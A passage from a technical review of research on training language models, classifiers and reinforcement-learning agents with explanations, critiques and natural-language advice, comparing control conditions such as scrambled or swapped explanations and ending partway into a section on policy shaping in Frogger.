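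Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as noise that prevents overfitting, much as noisy images can improve image classifiers. But noise can't be the whole reason, because dictionary words are just as noisy and helped much less. Perhaps words typical of reviews of conversations help the model use what it has already learned about good and bad replies.

The other half of the gain appeared only with real explanations, but it isn't clear that it came from their meaning. Real explanations contain information about the conversation, but they also differ from the random words in grammar and word order. Shah and colleagues didn't swap fluent explanations between conversations with the same score, which would have separated the effect of meaning from that of grammar and word order.

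### Lower loss without better answers

Test loss is an imperfect measure of the improvement. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right score, so it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For example, two models could both predict the wrong score, but the loss would be 2.3 for a model that gave the right score a probability of 10% and 4.6 for one that gave it 1%. Explanations could therefore reduce the loss by making a model less overconfident, without making it more accurate.

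*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without reasoning written by GPT-3.5. Training with the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved on 12 tasks, including at least five where accuracy fell. Reasoning written by stronger models still hurt performance on some tasks.

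The squared errors in Shah and colleagues' study suggest that the ratings themselves improved too. But most of the test scores came from the same language models as the training scores, so a lower error mainly means closer agreement with those models. Only one set of 500 conversations had ratings from human experts. On these, explanations reduced the error by 33% for naturalness and 26% for staying on topic, but by only 3% for comprehensiveness.

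Shah and colleagues also looked for an effect inside the model by measuring entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it favours one:

H = −Σ p log p.

They calculated a prediction after each of the model's 32 layers. Training with explanations raised the entropy in layers 26 to 31 and, in 16 of the 18 comparisons, slightly lowered it in the last layer. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation before a confident decision. However, they compared training with real explanations only to training without explanations, so random words might have produced the same pattern. A model that outputs only scores can settle on a number early, but one that must also produce thousands of different words may need to keep its middle layers more flexible.

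### Text before or after the answer

Shah and colleagues don't say whether their model gave the score before or after the explanation, and the order can matter a lot. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tried both orders in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, using reasoning written by a language model. The figures below are averages over three small models and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

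| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 69.9 |
| Shuffled reasoning, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 73.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 72.0 |

Reasoning placed after the answer helped most, and about 86% of its gain remained when the researchers scrambled the words. Extra computation at test time can't explain the gain, because the model answers before it reaches the reasoning.

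The choice of words did matter. The few words that most influenced another model's answers worked as well as the full reasoning, in any order. Words that people selected as important gave about half the gain on the one dataset where Wadhwa and colleagues tried them, and words selected with Word2Vec, an older tool for comparing word meanings, gave none. BabbleLabble similarly depended more on a word like "husband" than on the exact logic of the explanation.

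Scrambled text before the answer severely hurt performance, probably because the model had to write gibberish before answering. But irrelevant text in that position can help, as long as it is well formed. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 500,000 examples to find paths through mazes. Some models also trained on logs of a search program's steps, which are closer to demonstrations than to explanations. Models trained without logs found a valid path in 10.0% of test mazes, compared with 79.9% for those trained with the correct logs and 83.3% for those trained with logs from other mazes. On a different type of maze, which neither model had trained on, the model trained with logs from other mazes found a valid path in 11.7% of cases, compared with 0% for the model trained with correct logs.

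Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped logs grew. This is a strong reason not to assume that a gain comes from an explanation's meaning, but they trained most of their models from scratch on mazes alone, so the result may have little bearing on English explanations. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) lists similar findings for question answering, maths and programming.

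*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It examines 935 pieces of reasoning by a model that had seen the answer. In 438 of them, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the text. Training on these made performance collapse, while training on the other 497, which worked towards the answer first, did much less harm. The two groups also differed somewhat in problem difficulty, but this accounts for only part of the effect. If the same is true of human text, it is a problem for collections like e-SNLI, whose workers knew the label before writing their explanations.

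### Human explanations and planted shortcuts

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative control with human-written text in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They trained GPT-3 to write an explanation and then a label, using 1,000 examples per task. They chose the examples so that a spurious feature, such as the length of the input or a present-tense verb, matched the label perfectly. The test examples didn't have this correlation.

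The tasks besides e-SNLI were picking the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), judging whether a claim is true (CREAK) and spotting offensive social media posts (SBIC).

| Accuracy (%) | No planted feature, labels only | No planted feature, explanations | Planted feature, labels only | Planted feature, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
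| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

On ordinary data, explanations slightly lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, consistent with the earlier results on e-SNLI. When the data contained a planted feature, explanations helped a lot on CREAK and e-SNLI, a benefit that an ordinary benchmark would not have shown.

Hase and Bansal's explanations failed when a distractor matched the label perfectly, perhaps because their classifier, unlike GPT-3, didn't start out able to understand them. The workers who wrote the explanations didn't know about the planted features, so this method, unlike the ambiance instruction, doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut first.

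In a control on CREAK and e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label. Real explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points and swapped ones by 2.85, or 28% as much. This share is uncertain because the paper reports both 76.0% and 85.8% accuracy for the same model trained on e-SNLI labels with the present-tense feature. With the lower figure, the share would be about 38%. Either way, most of the gain depended on matching each explanation to its example.

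On CREAK, the model relied less on the planted features with real explanations than with swapped ones. The correlation between the feature and the model's predictions averaged 0.253 with real explanations, while the average for swapped explanations was 0.401 ignoring signs. With signs included, the swapped average was only 0.116, because one of the three values was −0.427, meaning that the model used the feature in reverse, and this offset the positive values.

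In a test on e-SNLI, explanations started to help only when the correlation between the planted feature and the label was above 0.8. On data with planted features, explanations raised the smallest GPT-3 model's score by 1.8 points on average and the largest model's by 6.9. The smallest model lost 13.2 points when the features weren't planted. Explanations written by GPT-3 worked almost as well as human ones, with gains of 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

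### Explanations in prompts

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in prompts that contained a few solved examples, each with a handwritten explanation. The model's parameters didn't change, so the explanations couldn't have helped by affecting the training loss. In the control prompts, the researchers scrambled the words of the explanations, moved explanations to the wrong examples, or replaced them with true statements that explained nothing. Real explanations helped the largest model more than these controls did, which suggests that it used the link between each example and its explanation. Ludan and colleagues note that explanations selected by hand for quality helped substantially more than unselected ones.

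Newer models benefit less from human explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B with six solved examples per prompt. Average accuracy on e-SNLI was 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with human ones. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, it was 79.1% without explanations and 77.3% with human ones. Explanations written by o3-mini lowered accuracy on e-SNLI to 60.8%.

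Model-written explanations did much better on other tasks. On a test of sarcasm, they raised accuracy from 58.7% to about 80%. But asking the models to reason step by step, with no examples, gave 75.2%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from getting the models to write out their reasoning before answering.

Dhaini and colleagues also swapped human explanations between examples. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on e-SNLI and didn't change on ECQA. Real explanations had hardly helped on e-SNLI, so the drop may mainly reflect harm from wrong explanations. The researchers allowed swaps between examples with different labels, so a pair labelled "contradiction" could receive a sentence saying that one "can not infer" the hypothesis. They compared the swapped prompts with ones whose examples they had specially selected, not with prompts that had no explanations.

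Human explanations can help one model and hurt another. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), adding them to prompts raised the F1 score of Claude Haiku 3 by 18% but lowered the score of a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 24%. Explanations written by a language model gave more reliable gains.

### What a study needs before it can credit meaning

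The most important control is a fluent explanation from another example with the same label. If real explanations work better than this control, the difference can't be due to extra text, typical vocabulary, or a leaked label. A string of random words of the same length still helps measure how much any text would help. A study should tune the amount of training separately for each version, since a model trained only on labels may overfit sooner, and should repeat each run. It should report accuracy as well as loss, and test the model on new cases without giving it their explanations.

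None of the studies above does all of this with human-written text. Ludan and colleagues come closest, but they didn't include random words. Nobody appears to have repeated Shah and colleagues' comparison with explanations written by people.

A recent experiment on model-written text shows why the swapped version matters. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a small model that imitates a group of AI agents, with their written analyses as part of its input. For the control, the researchers gave each agent's analyses to another agent from the same date and round, and trained the model three times. Swapping lowered the score by 4.5 points when the model predicted one step at a time from the recorded history. When the model continued from its own predictions, it scored 2.2 points higher with the real analyses than with none, but 2.7 points higher with the swapped ones.

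## Game-playing agents trained to predict explanations

Classifiers that learned to write explanations along with their labels seldom got better at choosing the labels on ordinary test data, but the same use of explanations worked very well for game-playing agents. In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to predict explanations of a game while they played it. These agents succeeded at least 90% of the time, whereas agents trained without explanations did little better than guessing on most versions of the game. A program wrote all the explanations, using information about the game that the agents couldn't see.

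### Finding the odd one out

In each round, the agent enters a room with four objects and has to choose the one that is unique in some way. One possible set is:

| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | striped | triangle | corner |
| B | red | checkered | tee | centre |
| C | blue | checkered | triangle | centre |
| D | blue | checkered | tee | corner |

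A is the odd one out because it is the only striped object. Two objects share each colour, shape and position, so the agent has to consider all four objects. If it saw only A, B and C, B would look like the odd one out in shape and C in colour.

The agent earns one point for choosing A and nothing for the others. When the agent stands next to an object, the program produces a property explanation, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses, the program produces a reward explanation, which for A is "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". For D, the same template would give "Incorrect because other objects are blue checkered tees or in-the-corner".

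The property explanations are a borderline case because they describe an object without giving a reason for anything. Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because the descriptions mention only the kinds of properties that can matter in the game.

The researchers built a two-dimensional version of the game, which the agent sees from above, and a three-dimensional version with a first-person view. In the second, the agent often can't see all the objects at once and has to remember them.

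### How predicting text can change what an agent does

The agent's image encoder turns each picture of the room into a list of numbers. Its memory, a transformer, combines this list with earlier ones and with the last reward to produce another list, m. Several small networks called heads take m as input. The policy head gives a probability for each action, the value head estimates how much reward is still to come, and the explanation head generates a sentence one word at a time.

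In the two-dimensional game, training minimises

L = L_policy + 0.5 L_value − 0.01 H + L_image + 0.033 L_explanation.

L_policy falls as the agent shifts towards actions that earned more than the value head expected, and L_value measures the errors in those expectations. H is the entropy of the policy, so subtracting it rewards the agent for continuing to try different actions. L_image measures how badly another head reconstructs the picture from m. The last loss is

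L_explanation = −Σ log p(w_k | m, w_1, …, w_(k−1)),

where w_k is the k-th word of the program's sentence. The researchers chose the weight of 0.033 to keep this loss roughly in balance with the reinforcement-learning losses early in training.

The explanation head isn't connected to the policy head, but both depend on the encoder and the memory. If φ stands for the parameters of those two parts and L_RL for the first three terms of the loss, then, leaving out the image term, training adjusts φ according to

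∂L/∂φ = (∂L_RL/∂m + 0.033 ∂L_explanation/∂m) · ∂m/∂φ.

The first term in the brackets is mostly noise early in training, because an untrained agent scores by luck. The second term is useful whenever there is a sentence to predict. To predict "uniquely horizontal-striped", the agent needs an m that records whether any other object has stripes. Once m contains that information, the policy head only has to learn to choose the object that m marks as unique, which is a simple rule.

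The agents learned to predict the explanations long before they mastered the game, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. They need no explanations at test time, so label leakage can't inflate their scores.

### Results in the basic game

Lampinen and colleagues repeated each experiment several times from different random starting points. The last two rows below come from a harder game in which the agents themselves have to carry out experiments.

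| Game | Runs per condition | Success with explanations (%) | Success without explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 5 | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Three-dimensional | 3 | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Experiments, easy | 4 | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Experiments, hard | 4 | 90.5 | 24.6 |

An agent that picked one of the four objects at random would succeed 25% of the time. There were few runs, but scores varied by only a point or two between runs, so chance can't explain differences this large.

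Agents without explanations scored 61.9% in the two-dimensional game because they learned to solve rounds in which position mattered and some in which colour mattered, but made little progress on shape and texture. In a simpler game where only position and colour mattered, explanations made no difference. When only shape and texture mattered, explanations sped up learning a lot, but agents without them also made some progress, which they had barely done when position and colour could matter too. So explanations seem to have helped partly by stopping agents from relying only on the easier properties.

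Explanations helped the agents by doing more than giving them extra information to predict. In the two-dimensional game, all the agents also learned to reconstruct a 99-by-99-pixel image at every step. The image contains far more information than a short sentence, but reconstructing it didn't enable agents without explanations to solve the game, and agents with explanations did just as well when the researchers removed this task.

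### When the rewards fit three rules

The researchers then built training rounds in which one object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards fitted three rules equally well, as the rewards in CoinRun fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". In the test rounds, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique property.

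Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one property chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time when that property was colour, the unique shape 87.5% when it was shape, and the unique texture 86.2% when it was texture. There were three runs for each kind of explanation.

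An overseer would hope for this result, because the rewards did not favour shape over colour. Hase and Bansal's classifier had failed in a similar situation, though it received explanations as input. The agents could learn what the words referred to because the properties varied independently from round to round. A triangle might be red in one round and blue in the next, so an agent could predict "triangle" reliably only by separating shape from colour.

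Without explanations, the agents favoured colour because it was the easiest property to detect. Learning to predict words about shape may have made shape the easiest property to find in m, without teaching the agents that shape was what the designers wanted. If so, any training that made shape easy to detect might have had the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions in a form other than language could probably serve the same purpose.

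One of their experiments suggests that learning to recognise the properties isn't always enough. In half of the rounds, they gave the agent a word such as "red" and rewarded it for choosing the matching object. This practice did little to help it learn the ordinary odd-one-out game. They tried this in only two runs, and not on the rounds where three rules fitted the rewards.

### Learning to experiment

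In the harder game, each episode has four rounds, and one hidden property determines the right answer in all of them. In the first three rounds, no object is unique, but the agent has a "magic wand" that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object per round. In the fourth round, the wand doesn't work, and one object is unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. A right answer is worth ten points in this round and one point in the earlier rounds.

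Suppose the agent finds two red objects and two blue ones. If it turns one of the red objects blue, the other will be the only red object, and choosing it tests whether colour is the hidden property. If the agent earns a point, then in the last round it should choose the object with the unique colour. If not, it can test shape or texture next. In the easy episodes, all the objects start out the same, so the agent can change an object and then choose it.

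In training, the reward explanations named the hidden property, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agents had to predict these sentences without reading them. After one failed test of colour, the hidden property could be either shape or texture, so the best prediction gives each a probability of about half. After a second failed test, only one possibility remains. To predict well, an agent therefore has to keep track of its earlier results, which it also needs to choose correctly in the last round.

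### Which explanations helped

The usefulness of property and reward explanations depended on the game. Either type alone was enough for agents to learn the two-dimensional game, though they learned faster with both. In the three-dimensional game, property explanations alone worked about as well as both together, perhaps because they helped agents remember objects that were out of view. In the hard experiments, agents learned nothing without reward explanations. The researchers ran each of these single-type tests only twice.

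The content of the explanations mattered a lot. In one control, the program described objects in the room or explained possible choices at random moments, regardless of what the agent was doing. Agents learned the basic game more slowly with these sentences and didn't learn to experiment. In another control, the program drew its sentences at random from those that could occur in any room. These sentences had the usual vocabulary and grammar but helped no more than having no explanations. In Shah and colleagues' study of a language model, by contrast, random words had produced almost half of the gain.

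The first control changed the timing of the sentences as well as their link to the agent's behaviour. Real explanations came when the agent was next to an object or had just made a choice, while control sentences came on about 10% of steps. The control sentences were also harder to predict, because the agent couldn't tell which object the next one would be about. Some of the difference may therefore be due to timing. But the completely irrelevant sentences didn't help in any of the games where the researchers tried them, and the obvious reason is that they had no useful content.

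Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help either. Agents that had to predict a sentence they also received as input did worse than agents that only had to predict it, presumably because they could copy the words without working out what was unique about the object.

### Why did agents gain when classifiers didn't?

In the classifier studies, reading explanations had sometimes helped, but learning to produce them had mostly made little difference.

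| Study | Author of the explanations | Gain from producing them | Gain from reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, e-SNLI | Crowd workers | None | – |
| Hase and colleagues, e-SNLI and CoS-E | Crowd workers | Not significant | – |
| Murty and colleagues, three tasks | Researchers | – | 3 to 11 F1 points |
| Hase and Bansal, number sequences | Program | – | About 37 points |
| Hase and Bansal, three real datasets | Crowd workers | – | Not significant |
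| Lampinen and colleagues, odd-one-out games | Program | 29 to 73 points | None |

Predicting explanations also helps agents trained without reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert program. Like a classifier, an imitating agent learns from the correct answer at every step. These agents learned the experiments more readily when they also predicted explanations. The result with three possible rules also held up, with three runs per condition. No episode appeared twice in training, so the explanations can't have helped by preventing the agents from memorising their examples.

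The agents may also have failed to benefit from reading explanations because they started with no knowledge of language. An agent that doesn't know what "red" means can ignore a sentence in its input without penalty, but if it ignores a sentence it has to predict, its loss stays high. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues described the experiments in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that, unlike the agents, already knew English. Its prompt contained four solved episodes, in which the hidden property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could handle the third property only if the prompt also included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

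Predicting explanations can also help models that already know English, so ignorance of language can't be the main reason that prediction helped. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve problems while a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote critiques of its answers. Llama could read each critique before trying again. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the critiques. The figures below are for first attempts, before the model has received any critique. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and MATH500 is a set of competition math problems.

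| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, reading critiques | Rewards, reading and predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 |

Reading critiques made a large difference on Binary Matrix but almost none on the other tasks, where predicting critiques helped. This resembles the result for the odd-one-out agents, although Llama may also have learned from the larger model. Song and colleagues didn't test whether predicting scrambled or irrelevant critiques would also help.

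### Tasks that are hard, but not too hard

The best-supported reason is that the agents' task was hard to learn from rewards alone, whereas the e-SNLI classifiers could learn most of what they needed from their labels. Explanations didn't help the agents either when only the easy properties mattered. An earlier study by Tulli and colleagues found no benefit from explanations in a simple symbolic game. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that those explanations didn't relate to the structure of the task, but the game's simplicity could also have been a factor.

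Song and colleagues explain mathematically why a model learns less from rewards when it rarely succeeds. If it succeeds on a fraction ε of its attempts, the signal-to-noise ratio of what it learns from rewards is at most proportional to √ε. Reliably estimating how to change even one feature then takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, or roughly a thousand for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A critique is informative even when the attempt fails. They also show that successes may provide information about only a few of the features the model needs, and that predicting critiques can fill in some of the others. The proof assumes that the attempts come from a fixed model and that the critiques cover the missing features, so it shows how prediction could help but doesn't establish how much it does.

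A study of another game suggests that the benefit also disappears when a task is too hard. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, used XLand-MiniGrid, in which an agent has to discover hidden rules for combining objects and receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. At every step, a program wrote five sentences giving the agent's position, its goal, its next subgoal, whether its last action had brought it closer, and what it was carrying. Most of these are descriptions, but the sentence about the last action comes close to an explanation. The loss again has an extra term for predicting the text:

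L = L_policy + 0.5 L_value − 0.05 H + L_text.

The researchers compared agents trained with and without L_text on 60 tasks, 15 at each level of difficulty, with ten runs per task.

| Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Easy | Both kinds of agent solved the tasks |
| Medium | Agents that predicted text did better on all 15 tasks |
| Hard | Agents that predicted text did better on 40% of the tasks, and neither kind solved the rest |
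| Hardest | Neither kind of agent solved the tasks |

Nasir and colleagues compared the sentences on two medium tasks. Those about the goal and subgoal helped little by themselves, while those about position and the last action worked well without them. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use explanations to convey a goal, because the text that speeds up learning may not be the text that describes the goal.

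Nasir and colleagues also looked for changes in the agents' features. When agents predicted text, facts such as whether the target was in view were easier to recover from their features, and those features varied in more independent ways. We would expect this if prediction improves the features that the policy uses. However, features also become more varied when an agent learns to complete a task, so the difference could be a result of success as well as a cause. The study had no control with irrelevant sentences.

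The contrast between agents and classifiers also depends partly on the test. Ludan and colleagues' classifiers gained substantially from writing explanations only when the training data contained a planted feature. This is consistent with the result for the agents trained on three possible rules, although these classifiers could also use the explanation they had just written when choosing a label.

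### Reading and predicting in the same robot

The comparisons so far involve different tasks and models. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested reading and predicting in the same robot-control system, using simulated tasks such as moving objects around a kitchen. Other models had annotated the training data with plans, subtasks, movements and object locations. The changes below are relative to a robot trained on actions alone.

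| Use of the annotations | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Learn to write them first, then learn to act | +5.4% |
| Learn to write them and to act at the same time | +1.9% |
| Read them in training without having to predict them | +2.9% |
| Use empty tokens instead | −3.8% |

The robot didn't need annotations at test time in any of the first three versions. Empty tokens made performance worse, which suggests that the gains didn't come from extra computation. Learning to write and act at the same time is most similar to how the odd-one-out agents were trained, and it produced the smallest gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that the robot had already learned a poor way of choosing actions by the time its features improved.

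The largest improvement in training came from combining the two uses. In this version, the robot learned to write the annotations and then choose an action after reading them, but some training examples left them out. It succeeded on about 90% of the standard tasks even when it wrote nothing at test time. In the odd-one-out agents, reading explanations had interfered with predicting them, probably because the agents were given the sentence they had to predict. The robot couldn't copy its annotations because it had to write each one before reading it. It also started from a model pretrained on language.

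Predicting text may help agents even when the text isn't an explanation. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language agents to predict what would happen after their actions, such as the output of a tool or a piece of code. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised success by 6.4 points on customer-service tasks and 10.7 points on tasks involving apps, compared with a method that only gave the feedback to a copy of the model to read. Tool output depends on what the agent has just done, as did the most useful sentences in the odd-one-out games.

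### Would it work with explanations written by people?

A program can produce a correct sentence for every step of every game, always using the same word for the same property. The odd-one-out agents needed many repetitions of similar sentences, and people are unlikely to write that many or word them so consistently. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could instead annotate recordings of past games. No published study appears to have trained a game-playing agent to predict explanations written by people.

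The result with three possible rules is also less informative for overseers because it relies on a program. To write the program, a designer must know which property should matter and be able to detect it in every round. Someone who can do that could probably also build levels in which the three rules lead to different rewards. Explanations would be most valuable when people can recognise the right reason in a particular case but can't write such a program, and the experiments didn't cover that situation.

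The closest test with human text used questions about films. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) used forward prediction, which Jason Weston had introduced earlier that year in *Dialog-based Language Learning*. The model answers a question and is then trained to pick the teacher's actual reply from a list of candidates. To do this well, it has to learn which answers lead to replies like "Yep!" and which lead to corrections.

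The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 questions with known answers. The model then answered 10,000 more, and crowd workers commented on each answer in their own words. One worker wrote, "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer", and suggested two better answers. The table shows accuracy on about 8,000 new questions.

| Training on the 10,000 answers | Accuracy without rewards (%) | Accuracy with a reward for every right answer (%) |
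|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewarded answers | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Predicting the comments | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Both | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Predicting the workers' comments added 6.6 points even when the model received a reward for every right answer, so prediction can work without templates. But the workers could see the correct answers and often included them in their comments. Rewards can't supply the right answer to a question the model got wrong, so the gain may have come from these extra labels rather than from the workers' reasons. Li and colleagues didn't compare comments that contained the answer with comments that only explained the mistake.

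Their simulations, in which a program wrote the replies, also revealed a problem with training the model only to predict replies. Once the model answered nearly every question correctly, it received almost nothing but praise, and it could predict the replies without using its answers. Its accuracy went from 100% to 30%, back to 100% and then to 29% over four rounds of training. Making the model answer at random half the time prevented these collapses, as did balancing the different kinds of reply in the training data.

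## Human advice turned into rewards and action choices

Learning to predict explanations changes an agent's choices only indirectly. An older line of research uses what people say to change the agent's choices, or its estimate of what is worth doing, directly. People mostly gave advice about what to do, and when they also gave reasons, the systems often discarded them.

### One sentence as a rule

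In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) built an agent that accepts advice in a simple programming language. A lecture at Kansas State University (2000) gives an example from a video game: if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, move east and then north. The system adds each rule to the agent's neural network as new units, which later training can adjust. Good advice significantly increased the agent's expected reward at any stage of training.

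Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to be able to give advice in English. Their agents played a form of simulated soccer in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two opponents. The parser rewrites a sentence piece by piece. For "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", the steps are:

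1. "Player 2 has the ball" becomes a condition, (bowner our {2}).
2. "Pass to player 10" becomes an action, (pass {10}).
3. "Player 2 should", followed by an action, becomes a directive, (do our {2} (pass {10})).
4. "If", followed by a condition and a directive, becomes a complete rule.

An algorithm learned such rewriting patterns from 500 coaching rules paired with English translations. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the others largely right.

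The rule then biases the agent's choice. The agent learns a value for each action, which estimates how long the keepers will keep the ball if it takes that action. When a rule's condition holds, the system adds 2 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2 from one it advises against. Suppose the learned values are 7 for holding the ball and 8 and 6 for passing to each of two teammates. A rule to hold the ball when no opponent is within 8 metres raises the first value to 9, so the agent holds. If holding turns out badly, its learned value falls, and once it drops below 6 the agent goes back to passing, so it can unlearn bad advice even though the rule stays the same.

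The researchers wrote four pieces of advice after watching the players' mistakes, and ran five trials with each. Players given the rule about holding the ball kept it consistently longer than players without advice, but didn't learn faster. These experiments used rules in the formal language, so they don't show how well the agents would have done with a parser that makes a mistake in most sentences.

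### Sorting explanations into advice and warnings

Rules like these need details such as "within 8 metres", which people rarely provide. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and colleagues asked five people to explain how to play the video game Mario Bros. They talked about objects, as in "Jump on enemies", and none mentioned a distance or a speed.

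Krening and colleagues attached each piece of advice to an object and let the agent find out where the advice applied. If the advice is to jump when there is a coin, the agent tries jumping a set number of times, such as 25, for each position of the coin. After that, it relies on its own experience. One agent learned that jumping quickly to the right works when an enemy is at a moderate distance on the right, but not when the enemy is directly overhead.

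The system also has to tell advice from warnings, such as "Do not fall into chasms." It gives an advised action an initial value of 2,000 and an action someone has warned against a value of −2,000, then adds up the values for all the objects in view. In the paper's example, a coin and an enemy are in view. The advice is to move right for coins and jump right for enemies, and the warnings are not to move left for coins or walk right into enemies.

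| Action | Initial value for coin + enemy | Learned value for coin + enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Walk right | 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 + 0 = −2,000 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Jumping right ranks best in both columns, but the other two actions swap ranks. The agent at first treated all warnings as equally serious and had to learn from experience that hitting an enemy is much worse than missing a coin.

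One participant gave a reason with their advice, saying, "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life." Such reasons could have given the system useful information, but it did not use them, and they made sentences harder to classify as advice or warnings. For this task, the researchers used a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It had been trained on film reviews, and it mistook "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" for a warning.

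The remedy was to split each negative sentence into clauses and treat the sentence as advice if at least half of them were positive or neutral. This raised accuracy from 56% to 83% on explanations in the participants' own words, and from 50% to 86% on a second set, where the researchers had asked for one action per object. But only 4 of the 44 sentences in the second set were warnings, so a program that called every sentence advice would have been more accurate, at 91%.

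Krening and colleagues trained their agents with answers from a survey, not with these spoken explanations. The same five people picked an action for each object from a list, and there was one agent per person. With the best of the five people's advice, Mario fell into about 16% of chasms after 400 rounds of training, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. In an example with coins and one person's advice, adding warnings roughly doubled the reward.

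The way the researchers asked for advice affected its quality. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, yet nobody said how to deal with them when explaining freely. Three people did when asked aloud to name an action for each object, and all five did in the survey, which showed pictures of the objects. But almost every answer to the spoken request was "jump", and a player who only jumps straight up eventually loses. Krening and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of answering in a required form. Asking for a single action may also have encouraged people to leave out the direction.

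An agent that received deliberately harmful advice soon caught up with one that received none. Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from, because following it earned some reward and few of the alternatives were better. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), by contrast, the teacher can override earlier advice by contradicting it.

### Policy shaping in Frogger

In policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, the agent combines its own action probabilities with those suggested by a teacher. If Pr_q(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and Pr_c(a) is the teacher's, then

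Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′),

where the sum covers all the actions. Suppose an agent is choosing between three actions:

| Action | Agent | Advice | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The agent preferred going up but will now usually go left. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, very confident advice can almost rule out an action. If the agent instead adds 2 to a value, what it has learned can still outweigh the advice.

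Usually, a person has to watch the agent and judge its actions, and those judgements apply only to the situations where they were given. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used language to extend the advice to new situations. Their agent played Frogger, in which it had to cross rows of moving obstacles. It earned 100 points for reaching the far side, and lost 10 for dying and 1 for any other move.

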